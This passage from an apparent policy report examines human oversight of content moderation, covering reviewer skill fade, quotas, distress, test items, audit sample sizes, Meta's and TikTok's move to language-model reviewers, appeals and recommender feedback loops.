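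Skill can also fade. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the moments when the machine fails. If software settles all the clear cases, a new reviewer may see little except borderline ones and never learn what an ordinary violation looks like. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and having organisations help them maintain their skills. Much of their evidence comes from people who write or program with AI, so it remains unclear how fast moderators lose skill. A monthly session of judging ordinary videos without scores would give reviewers practice and provide a way to measure their skill.

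### Time quotas

According to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025), moderators often have to decide within about 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times a shift. The breast screening experts had no such limit and took a median of 36 seconds per woman.

Evidence on how quotas affect accuracy is indirect. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between search tasks with and without time limits, but the tasks with strict limits may also have been easier. In other experiments, making people wait before they answered did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect. Giving reviewers more time per item may therefore do little to help them catch rare violations they aren't expecting. Extra time should help more when they need to watch a video to the end, look up a rule or ask a colleague.

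Giving reviewers time to consult colleagues reduces the number of videos they can review. Suppose reviewers at the invented service discuss one video in fifty with a colleague for five minutes. Each discussion takes ten minutes of working time, five for each person, which raises the average time per video from 1 minute to 1.2 and cuts daily capacity from 144,000 videos to 120,000. The service could make time for this by reviewing fewer low-value items, but under a quota of one video a minute, reviewers would have to make up the time by rushing the next ten videos.

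### Distress from harmful material

Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company. Of those surveyed, 24.4% reported moderate to severe psychological distress and 28.8% had low wellbeing. Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Scores hardly differed between the weekly or monthly group and those who saw it less often. The survey was done only once, so it cannot establish that the exposure caused the distress. Half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

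These figures give some support to limiting daily exposure. If 40 reviewers handle graphic videos every working day, spreading the same work over 200 people would give each person one day of it a week. But five times as many people would see the material, and each would get a fifth of the practice at judging it. A trial could show whether the lower individual exposure is worth these drawbacks.

Employers also offer training and counselling. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators in a resilience programme at the outsourcing company TaskUs. Their average secondary traumatic stress (symptoms from exposure to other people's trauma) was 21.1 on a 50-point scale in the first three months and 21.2 after about a year, while burnout rose slightly.

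The study had no comparison group, and its researchers work for TaskUs. Only 131 people completed the last survey. They started with an average stress score of 20.2, compared with 21.8 for the 180 who did not complete it, so the final average may leave out some of the people who coped worst. Some of the 180 had joined too late to reach a third survey.

Another approach is to alter the images that reviewers see. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 309 people, who acted as moderators and judged 32 images, most of them disturbing. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the images blurred, in greyscale or unaltered. Mood and anxiety worsened about equally in all three groups, and unwanted memories of the images were about equally frequent. In a second study, 365 people chose their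 own format. Those who picked blurring or greyscale fared no better than the 70% who chose the unaltered images.

An earlier trial with working moderators did find better mood after two weeks of greyscale images. Lewitzka and colleagues suspect that those moderators expected to feel better because they had first spent two weeks with unaltered images. Their own sessions lasted about 35 minutes, so they could not detect a benefit that builds up over months. They also left out participants who made too many mistakes, so their results are a poor guide to whether blurring harms accuracy. For text, *HateBuffer* (2025) tested a tool that softens the wording of hateful posts. Reviewers using it took longer and their measured fatigue did not change, although interviews suggested some benefit to wellbeing. Blurring is easy enough to offer as an option, but a service should not treat it as a substitute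 for reducing exposure.

### Test items with known answers

A service can add test videos to the review queue whose correct answers its staff have already agreed on. These measure reviewers' accuracy and may also improve it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, when only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 test displays, many or all of them with a T, and revealed the answer after each, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

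Later experiments suggested that the test items worked by making targets seem more common. This would explain why feedback on test items helps while feedback on every ordinary item does harm. When students searched for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter appeared more often in the test displays, so test clips of street fights may not help a reviewer notice coded threats.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tested seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases led to no more detections than having two people screen each case. Many countries nevertheless require airports to add fictitious weapons to X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train screeners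 and monitor their performance. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain.

Measuring a decline takes more test items than managers might expect. Suppose a reviewer's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, the number of test items needed in each period is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ (0.80 − 0.70)² ≈ 290

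The first bracket sets the two risks, the second reflects chance variation in the results, and the last is the size of the fall. If 5% of a reviewer's 360 daily videos are test items, the reviewer judges 18 a day and needs 16 working days to reach 290. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would need about 1,090 items in each period, or three months of work. Ten reviewers together would judge 290 test items in two days, but their average could hide one person's decline.

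A 290-item test of whether a reviewer is missing more violations must contain only violations. In a queue where one video in a hundred breaks the rules, staff would have to sample about 29,000 videos at random to find that many, so they need to plant known violations in the queue instead. They need to replace these regularly, because rules change and reviewers come to recognise old clips.

### Second reviews

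In English breast screening, two specialists examine each woman's mammograms separately, and a third reader or a group settles any disagreement. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* is the protocol for a trial in which the two specialists read each batch in opposite orders, so that they would not both be tired when they reached the same woman's mammograms. The change made no difference in short sessions.

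The next table compares several review arrangements for the queue in which one video in a hundred breaks the rules. Each reviewer catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless videos, and one reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to another's.

| Arrangement | Violations caught | Harmless videos wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right | Videos judged per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
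| One reviewer | 90% | 5% | 15% | 144,000 |
| Second reviewer checks flags only | 81% | 0.25% | 77% | 136,000 |
| Two reviewers, either can flag | 99% | 9.75% | 9% | 72,000 |
| Two reviewers, third settles disagreements | 97% | 0.7% | 58% | 68,700 |

Checking only the flagged videos removes most wrong flags for about 6% more work, but it cannot catch violations that the first reviewer missed. The third reviewer reduces both kinds of error but halves capacity. Real gains would be smaller, since a video that misleads one reviewer tends to mislead the others. Becker and colleagues describe mixed laboratory results on whether a second searcher reduces the low-prevalence effect. The second reviewer should not see the first decision, because anchoring on it may leave the second judgement adding little.

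### When reviewers disagree

*Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024) treats agreement between moderators as a sign that a decision follows the rules. That is reasonable when people judge separately and carefully, but agreement can also arise by chance. Two reviewers who each flag 2% of videos at random will agree on 96% of them, because they both clear nearly everything. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

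kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance, as with the random pair. But it also depends on how common violations are. Two of the reviewers from the table agree on 89% of videos when 20% are violations, and their kappa is 0.67. When 1% are violations, they agree on 90% and their kappa drops to 0.13, although neither has become less accurate. This makes kappa misleading for comparing teams whose queues have different violation rates. Agreement statistics also can't detect a mistake that every reviewer makes.

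Low agreement has several possible causes that call for different responses. A careless reviewer will often contradict their own earlier decision when the same video comes back a few weeks later. Rest, training or a lighter load may help. If reviewers repeat their earlier answers but still disagree with one another, the rule may be unclear. For example, when Lewitzka and colleagues were preparing their images, more than 93% of test participants agreed that 14 images broke the rules, but for ten others the figure ranged from about 35% to 89%. One of the ten showed a knife at someone's throat but no wound. Greater care would not settle whether that counts as torture, so whoever writes the rule has to decide.

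Disagreement may also follow language or country. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* reports a global survey that asked ordinary internet users how severe they found different kinds of harm. Surveys like this can help a company judge whether a split among its reviewers reflects a wider difference between cultures. If it does, the company must choose between one standard and several. If it takes a majority vote instead, it makes that choice without anyone noticing and favours whichever culture supplied more reviewers.

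### Oversight as a job

Reviewers also have to want to keep doing the work well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 people who had experience grading students' work. Each person had 20 minutes to check an AI model's grading of 82 test answers, which allowed less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants began by regrading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. One participant instead looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. Others checked whatever was easiest or most fun, which may keep people cheerful but leaves the hard errors unchecked.

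The participants wanted to understand their role, know how the AI reached its grades, contribute something meaningful, and talk with colleagues. Faas and colleagues drew twelve design considerations from these needs and a theory of good work. These include varied tasks, feedback on what an intervention changed, some choice of method and timing, and contact with other overseers. One proposed screen has a button to change a grade but none to accept it, so that people do not feel obliged to approve every answer. A video service could use the same design for staff who look for patterns in a classifier's decisions.

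Some of the participants' ideas could weaken oversight. One idea was to start with the grades in which the AI had least confidence, which would leave its confident mistakes unexamined. Another, from one group, was a chatbot with a human name and face, which the researchers warn may increase bias. The workshops involved only 12 people and one short task, and they didn't measure accuracy, so the designs they produced still need to be tested.

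### Whether adding a person helps

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) criticises lawmakers for adding a person to an automated system and expecting to get both the software's speed and consistency and the person's flexibility and understanding of context. It calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists, dating back to 1951, of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". But the combination is a new system with failures of its own. The person may slow the software down and make its decisions less consistent, while the software works too fast for the person to consider context.

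One example is the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched the new navigation system to manual mode because it was prone to errors. He did not know that manual mode removed safeguards and let the crew transfer steering between stations by accident. The display showed which station was in control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy blamed the captain and charged him with homicide.

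Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person overseeing an automated system might have, and want lawmakers to specify which they intend. A moderator might be there to correct errors, to give users reasons, to slow the system down or to take the blame. Moderators need time, evidence and authority to correct errors, but can take the blame without any of these. If a company has not chosen a role, nobody can tell whether its reviewers are succeeding.

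This is an objection to careless design, and Crootof and colleagues accept that people and machines can work well together. They note that for a time, teams of chess players and computers beat both the best people and the best programs. Breast screening is a closer parallel to moderation, although both readers are human. Only about one woman in a hundred had cancer, and the work was repetitive, yet screening found 81% of the cancers detected either at screening or through symptoms in the next three years. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculate that in a programme screening 2 million women a year, the difference in recall rates between the start and end of a session amounts to 28,400 unnecessary recalls. Longer uninterrupted sessions could avoid some of these without missing more cancers.

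The data did not include a screening programme with only one reader, so they cannot show how much the second reader adds. Readers in cancer screening can also learn from their misses more easily than moderators can, because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent in time, while a harmful video that a reviewer wrongly cleared may never be noticed.

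## Language models as first reviewers, with people checking them

In the arrangements described so far, software picks out suspicious items and people judge them. Some large platforms now have language models judge items first and people check a share of the results. A language model, like those behind chatbots, is software that has been trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. A company can run more copies of a model when uploads surge, so a shortage of reviewers no longer limits how many items get a decision, but each human check now has to represent many more decisions.

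### From a written policy to a decision

An older classifier learns a rule from thousands of examples that people have labelled, so when staff change the rule, they usually need to label new examples and retrain the classifier. A language model can apply the written rule directly. The software gives it the policy text, the post and some context, such as a video's transcript or the account's history. The model returns a decision, often with a reason, and the software carries it out unless the case belongs to a category that staff have reserved for people.

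People write the policy, audit samples of the model's decisions, decide appeals and handle the high-risk cases. The policy needs more careful wording than it did for human reviewers, who can ask a colleague what a vague rule means. A model will apply some interpretation of the rule to every post. Editing one sentence can change thousands of decisions the same day, so a service should treat the edit as a change to the system and put it through launch review.

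Suppose the invented video service gives a language model the 130,000 jobs that reach its review queue on an ordinary day. The model passes 5% of them to people and excludes 26,000 videos from recommendations, and one in ten of the affected uploaders appeals. Staff also audit 1% of the jobs, with two people judging each one separately.

| Human task | Items per day | Minutes per item | Reviewers needed |
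|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk or uncertain cases | 6,500 | 3 | 54 |
| Appeals | 2,600 | 5 | 36 |
| Audit of random decisions | 1,300 | 2 | 7 |

These tasks need just under 100 of the 400 reviewers, even though people now spend three to five minutes, instead of one, on a hard case. The service could use the other 300 for even more careful work, or it could lay them off.

The jobs left to people are harder in some ways. Reviewers of hard cases get little practice with ordinary violations, and auditors see few mistakes. If the model is wrong 3% of the time, an auditor who checks 360 decisions a day will see only about 11 mistakes, so the audit needs planted test items, as the review queue does.

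### Meta's replacement of reviewers in 2026

In December 2025, Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it would move to language models over the next few years and need less human review wherever the work was easy to automate.

In a fuller announcement in March 2026, Meta said it would deploy the new systems once they consistently outperformed its current methods, and would rely less on outside vendors. It reported that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* noted that Meta employed thousands of contractors to review content and had not said how many it would cut.

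In Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people would still write the policies, train and test the models, and monitor performance after deployment. They would also make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police.

In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of all human review requests at Meta, according to The Decoder's summary, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper expected the change to save billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputed that cost was the motive. Meta said that in tests since March its models had made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations.

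Some employees disagreed. One told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that the fast rollout had too little oversight. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that internal critics thought the company lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta denied. Meta had also begun automating its risk assessments of new features in 2025.

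The Guardian published further staff accounts in November. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24, 2026) reports that employees described "skeleton teams" after layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds. They said that the tools handled nuance badly, especially outside English, and that users had few ways to correct a wrong removal. One employee quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Meta repeated its 13% and 10% figures and rejected suggestions of political bias.

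The Guardian also cited a monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Some of the rise may be due to the group becoming better known and so hearing of more cases, and the counts do not separate the new models' decisions from those of older tools or people.

Meta's regular reports show little sign of a general collapse. Its "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct, was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% and 92% respectively at the end of June 2026, which means roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was still wrong. Precision also leaves out violations the systems missed, and the June figures predate most of the period that the Guardian's sources described.

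### What an average can hide

Meta's comparison with human reviewers can't be judged without knowing how many violations the reviewers catch. Catching 10% more would mean 99 of every 100 violations if reviewers catch 90, but only 55 if they catch 50. In its statement, Meta gave neither the reviewers' original error rate nor an explanation of who decided which answers were correct.

An average across all languages can also improve while results get worse for users of some languages. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 900 in large languages and 100 in small ones. A model that makes 20% fewer mistakes in the large languages and 50% more in the small ones will make 720 + 150 = 870 mistakes. That is 13% fewer overall, the same figure Meta reported. The real distribution may be nothing like this, but the published average is as consistent with this example as with an improvement in every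 language.

Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. These figures don't measure how accurate the systems are in each language, which was the employees' complaint.

The type of mistake matters too, but wrongly removing a holiday video and wrongly clearing a threat count the same in a simple total. A useful report would list missed violations separately from wrong removals, break both down by language and type of harm, and give the number of decisions behind each figure.

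### TikTok's cuts

TikTok has also reduced its moderation staff, but has said less about what replaces them. In July 2025 it announced plans to cut 150 trust and safety jobs in Berlin and move the work to AI or outside contractors, according to Eurofound, the EU agency that tracks large restructurings. About 400 moderators in London lost their jobs before Christmas that year. TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege ‘Union Busting’* (2026) reports that the redundancy process began a week before a planned vote on union recognition. Three former employees brought a legal claim, which TikTok called baseless.

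The next planned cuts were in Dublin. Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) records about 300 planned job losses there in July 2026, most of them in trust and safety, and lists AI and automation as part of the plan. However, The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) reported that the company attributed that month's global cuts to centralising staff in key hubs, not to AI moderation. The Irish Times' *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026) reported that by September TikTok was planning another round in Dublin.

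TikTok usually reports the share of rule-breaking content that automated systems remove. TBIJ's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024) gives it as 80%, and *TikTok cuts threaten hundreds of UK content moderator jobs amid AI shift* gives it as 85% by the time of the London cuts. This share is even less informative about accuracy than Meta's averages. It would rise if the software improved, but also if TikTok dismissed the people who used to find what the software missed.

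### What outside tests cover

Meta ran its comparisons itself, so independent tests would be valuable, particularly for small languages. Many existing tests use material that is simpler than a real feed. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) observes that researchers had tested language models on harmful content almost exclusively one sentence at a time, leaving their performance on long threads, forums and conversations among several users largely unexplored. Such tests would not include a threat spread over six replies, or an insult that is plainly a joke between friends.

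Newer benchmarks come closer to a moderator's work. *GMP* (2026) covers posts that break several rules at once and rules that change. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) examines how models respond to the criteria they are given, which matters if the written policy is supposed to control the decision. For local languages, *LionGuard 2* (2025) relied on people with linguistic expertise to make its translations accurate and culturally faithful.

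None of these can replace a test on a platform's own posts, because the platform's policy, its mix of languages and the tricks of its rule-breakers all differ from those in a public benchmark. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, therefore urge the company to publish its tests and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*).

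### One mistake repeated everywhere

Two systems with the same error rate can do different damage. Suppose there are ten harmless memes, each with 1,000 clips. If human reviewers misjudge 10% of the clips of every meme, they wrongly exclude 100 clips of each. If a language model classifies nine memes perfectly but misclassifies the tenth as a threat, it excludes all 1,000 of that meme's clips. Both make 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 decisions.

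Someone who posted ten clips of the tenth meme would lose one on average under human review, but all ten under the model, and perhaps their account too if the service counts violations. If the meme belongs to one town or one political movement, that whole group disappears from recommendations at once. Statisticians call such mistakes correlated, because one error makes others more likely.

Correlated mistakes also make second opinions less useful. Extra human reviewers catch many of one another's mistakes because their mistakes partly differ, but asking the same model three times may catch none. Using models from different companies could help, though models trained on similar data may share some mistakes.

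Meta's banks of banned images, an older kind of automation, show how long a repeated mistake can last. Meta automatically removes copies of any image in these banks. In 2022, The Verge reported on an Oversight Board decision about a cartoon that had been added to a bank by mistake. Of the 215 people who appealed against its removal, 98% won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case. The Board warned that these banks can amplify one reviewer's mistake. Meta could have avoided most of the later removals if a few successful appeals had triggered a check of the bank.

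The same rule would suit a language model. Software can group successful appeals by subject, phrase or language, and alert staff when one group grows. Correlated mistakes are easier to fix in this case, because a correction to the policy or model can fix every similar decision, while scattered human mistakes have no single cause to correct.

Measurement can fail along with moderation if both use similar models. Meta said in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, that it was starting to use AI to help estimate prevalence, the share of all views that go to content breaking the rules. In the next report, it credited language models with cutting the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. The improvement may well be real, but a model that fails to recognise some kind of violation will neither remove it nor count it. The estimate therefore needs a sample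 that people have judged without the model's help.

### How many decisions to audit

A random audit sample is a set of items that software draws by chance for human review, whatever the model made of them. Suppose auditors check some of the model's decisions and find no mistakes. The true error rate could still be above zero, because the sample might have missed them. If the error rate is p, the chance of finding no mistakes in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that the audit leaves plausible, at the usual 95% confidence:

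upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Decisions checked, with no mistakes found | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A clean audit of 300 decisions can miss a high error rate in a single language. If the service works in 30 languages and divides the audit equally, each language gets 10 decisions, and finding no errors in those 10 rules out only error rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. A model that misjudged one in five Tamil videos would still have about an 11% chance of passing the Tamil part of the audit.

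To bring the limit down to 1% in every language, auditors would have to check 300 decisions in each, or 9,000 in all. At one minute per decision, 25 people could do this in a day. Checking five types of harm separately in each language raises the total to 45,000, about 1% of what the invented service's 400 reviewers can judge in a month. A large company could do this if it still employed enough people who knew each language.

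The audit must also assess removals and clearances separately. In a queue where 1% of videos break the rules, a model that cleared everything would be right 99% of the time and have about a 5% chance of passing a 300-decision audit without a mistake. A sample of 300 removals gives a fair estimate of how many were wrong, but missed violations are harder to find. If the model catches 90% of violations, only about one cleared video in 1,000 is a violation, and a random sample of 300 cleared videos will contain none about three times in four. Auditors can sample more heavily from videos that users reported or that were difficult for the model to classify, then weight the results by each group's actual share of cleared videos.

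Auditors also make mistakes. An auditor who wrongly flags 5% of harmless videos would disagree with a perfect model on about 15 out of 300 of them. Disagreements should go to a second person and then to a specialist before anyone counts them as the model's errors. Auditors should also decide before they see the model's answer and explanation, since a fluent explanation may be more persuasive than a score alone.

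The audit has to start again whenever the company changes the model, because a new model may be better on average and still make mistakes that the old one did not. The Decoder reports, for example, that Meta recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark.

### What the shift gains and loses

Speed is a strong argument for using language models as first reviewers. A harmful video can collect most of its views before a person reaches it, and a model can judge it within seconds of upload. A model also doesn't get tired, and can interpret a rule the same way in every office. Aswad and colleagues list other possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and better moderation in languages that have had few reviewers.

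Using language models as first reviewers would also mean that fewer people have to look at the worst material. Meta says that repetitive reviews of graphic content are better suited to technology. Moderators report distress from their work, so this benefit deserves considerable weight even if the model is no more accurate than they are. The remaining reviewers would benefit less if they mostly get the severe cases.

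However, Aswad and colleagues point out that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and may not keep up with a fast-moving crisis. Local people often know what a new slogan means before any policy mentions it. APC, a civil society network, makes a related objection in *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. It notes that the 8,000 jobs Meta cut in May 2026 included some in its integrity teams, and argues that people in politically unstable places bear most of the risk when such teams shrink.

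Dismissed reviewers take with them their knowledge of local slang and of how rule-breakers adapt, and Meta would need months to recruit and train replacements if the model proved unreliable. Meta's models also learn from past human decisions, and people make fewer new decisions as they do less of the reviewing.

Meta's results on scams and sexual solicitation make a reasonable case for letting language models review those cases first, with audits, but they don't justify halving the teams that handle political speech in small languages. A cautious company would switch to this approach for one language and one type of harm at a time, and keep the existing reviewers until it had the audit results for that combination.

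### Human review of appeals

Appeals matter more when the first decision is automatic, because an appeal may be the first time a person looks at the case. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, retells a New York Times report about Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review.

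Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases are no evidence that the new models make more mistakes, though they still tell us something about appeals. Meta says that people make the final decision when an account is disabled, while Constantin describes Hanson's appeal as automated. Users cannot tell which is true in their own case, and more than 60,000 have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals.

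The Oversight Board reached similar conclusions in *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*. It agreed that Meta was right to disable an account that had threatened a journalist, but asked for fairer procedures. It said users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal, learn what part automation played, and get priority for human review in borderline cases.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets users complain about a platform's moderation decisions, including decisions to demote a post or suspend an account. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. A platform may therefore use a language model to make the first decision and to help with the complaint, but it may not let the model decide the complaint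 alone.

The Article does not say how much time or independence the human reviewer must have. A reviewer who sees the model's verdict first and has 15 seconds to confirm it may satisfy a narrow reading of the rule but correct very few mistakes. A better process would show reviewers the user's reasons before the model's answer and let them reverse the decision without a manager's approval. To check whether this works, the service could plant known model mistakes among the appeals and count how many the reviewers overturn.

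## Feedback loops between recommendations, reviews and training data

When a reviewer overturns a wrong removal, the service restores the video and gains a label that may help train its next model. Users' clicks also become training data. A feedback loop forms when a system's outputs shape the data that engineers next train it on. Three loops matter for oversight. In the first, recommended items get more clicks, which lead the system to recommend them more. In the second, a classifier's outputs determine which items get labeled, and those labels are used to train it. In the third, recommendations change what users want and what creators make. Clicks and labels can misrepresent the videos, and better sampling partly corrects this. But if recommendations have changed people's tastes, the data may already be accurate, and correcting it will not restore the old tastes.

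### Clicks that earn more exposure

Suppose two cooking videos are equally good, but one went up an hour earlier and gained a lead. The service shows the earlier video 900 times and the later one 100 times. One in ten viewers clicks on whichever video they are shown.

| | Earlier video | Later video |
|---|---|---|
| Showings | 900 | 100 |
| Clicks | 90 | 10 |
| Clicks per showing | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of exposure | 0.9 | 0.1 |
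| Clicks ÷ chance of exposure | 100 | 100 |

Raw clicks make the earlier video look nine times as popular, but both videos get the same number of clicks per showing. If the service divides the next 1,000 showings in proportion to clicks, the split stays at about 900 to 100. If it gives every showing to the video with more clicks, the later video gets none and nobody finds out that it was just as good.

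The last row of the table shows exposure weighting, which divides each click by the chance that the service would show that video. A click on the later video counts as 10 and a click on the earlier one as about 1.1. The totals estimate how many clicks each video would have received if the service had shown it all 1,000 times.

Weighting fails if the service never shows a video, because there are no clicks to weight. Its estimates become erratic when the chance of showing a video is tiny. Suppose a video would get 100 clicks if the service always showed it, but the service shows it only 1 time in 1,000. About nine times in ten, it will get no clicks. Otherwise it will usually get one, which weighting counts as 1,000. Engineers can cap the weights, but this brings back some of the original bias.

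The recorded chance of exposure may also be wrong. A log may show that the service sent a video to a phone, but not whether the user scrolled far enough to see it. If the earlier video went mainly to keen cooks and the later one to everybody, equal click rates don't mean equal quality. Engineers then need the chance of exposure for each pair of user and video. Even with perfect weights, a video with a misleading thumbnail can get as many clicks per showing as a good one.

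*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes a related error with films. A recommender that keeps acting on its own earlier estimates can wrongly treat two users as having the same tastes, and then recommend the same films to both. Recommending at random avoids this error. As a remedy, the paper proposes estimating how a user would rate a film if the system showed it to them, rather than how people rated the films they happened to see.

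### Labels chosen by the classifier they train

The selective labels problem is older than content moderation. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that person, so defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample. D'Amour makes the general point in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system that people want to improve.

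Suppose 0.5% of the invented video service's 2 million daily uploads, or 10,000 videos, break the rules. The classifier sends 6,500 of them to reviewers and acts automatically on 1,500. The other 2,000, mostly a new kind of investment scam, score too low for either, so they get no labels. If engineers treat unreviewed videos as harmless when they retrain the classifier, they add 2,000 mislabeled examples to the training data for each day of uploads, and the next version may score the scam even lower.

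Tests on reviewed videos would not reveal this, because the classifier could become more accurate on the 130,000 items in the queue while missing more of the scam. A long queue makes the problem worse by slowing learning as well as decisions, since labels arrive only when reviewers reach the items. Lykouris and Weng point out that the software's choices about what to admit and in what order affect this delay.

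The click loop also affects which items get reviewed. Many review queues rank items by predicted views, so a harmful video with little early exposure may get a low priority and few user reports.

### Recommendations that change users and creators

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interests respond to what the system shows. In the simulation, the user's interest in an item determines the chance of a click. A click shifts that interest by a small amount, and a skip shifts it by the same amount in the other direction. The system picks five of 100 items at each step, for 5,000 steps.

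Under four of the five methods tested, recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. The exception was random recommendation, under which interests drifted much more slowly. Jiang and colleagues also prove that a user's interest in an item shown indefinitely will become extreme if that interest tends to rise once it is high enough and fall once it is low enough.

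The model's result depends mostly on that condition. The model sets no ceiling on interest and leaves out boredom and influences from outside the service. It shows that a recommender can speed up or slow down a drift that people are already prone to, but not how prone they are. Jiang and colleagues cite mixed evidence from real services. On the film site MovieLens, the range of films that users saw recommended and engaged with narrowed over time. A Facebook study found that people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did.

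Creators also respond to what a system recommends. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) notes that Amazon and Netflix make programmes based on data about what their customers consume. If a video service promotes celebrity rumours, it can expect creators to upload more of them the next month. People who break the rules also change their wording to get past a classifier, so last year's labels may describe tricks they no longer use.

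### What repeated retraining does

Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users who each chose one item per step. They compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that had access to each user's true preferences. They trained the recommenders once, after 50 steps, in one version of the simulation and retrained them at every step after the tenth in the other.

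The researchers measured how alike users had become by pairing each user with the most similar other user and dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Two people who each watched 50 videos, ten of them the same, would score 10 ÷ 90, or 11%. After a single round of training, users' behaviour became slightly more alike, then returned to the level under the ideal recommender. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, without making them better off. Users who got the least value from their choices had generally become most like the user they were paired with.

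This result depends on how the measurement pairs users. Chaney and colleagues paired them by the recommender's estimate of their preferences, which changes at each retraining. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, spent months reproducing the simulation and at first paired users by their true preferences, a difference of one line of code. With that pairing, two of the common recommenders made users less alike than the ideal one did.

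Both definitions are reasonable, so the simulation does not establish that retraining makes people's behaviour too uniform. Winecoff and colleagues also note that some simulations compare users with one another, while others compare a user with their own past. A recommender could broaden what each person watches and still make everyone's viewing more alike, so a company that reports on "diversity" should say which kind it measured.

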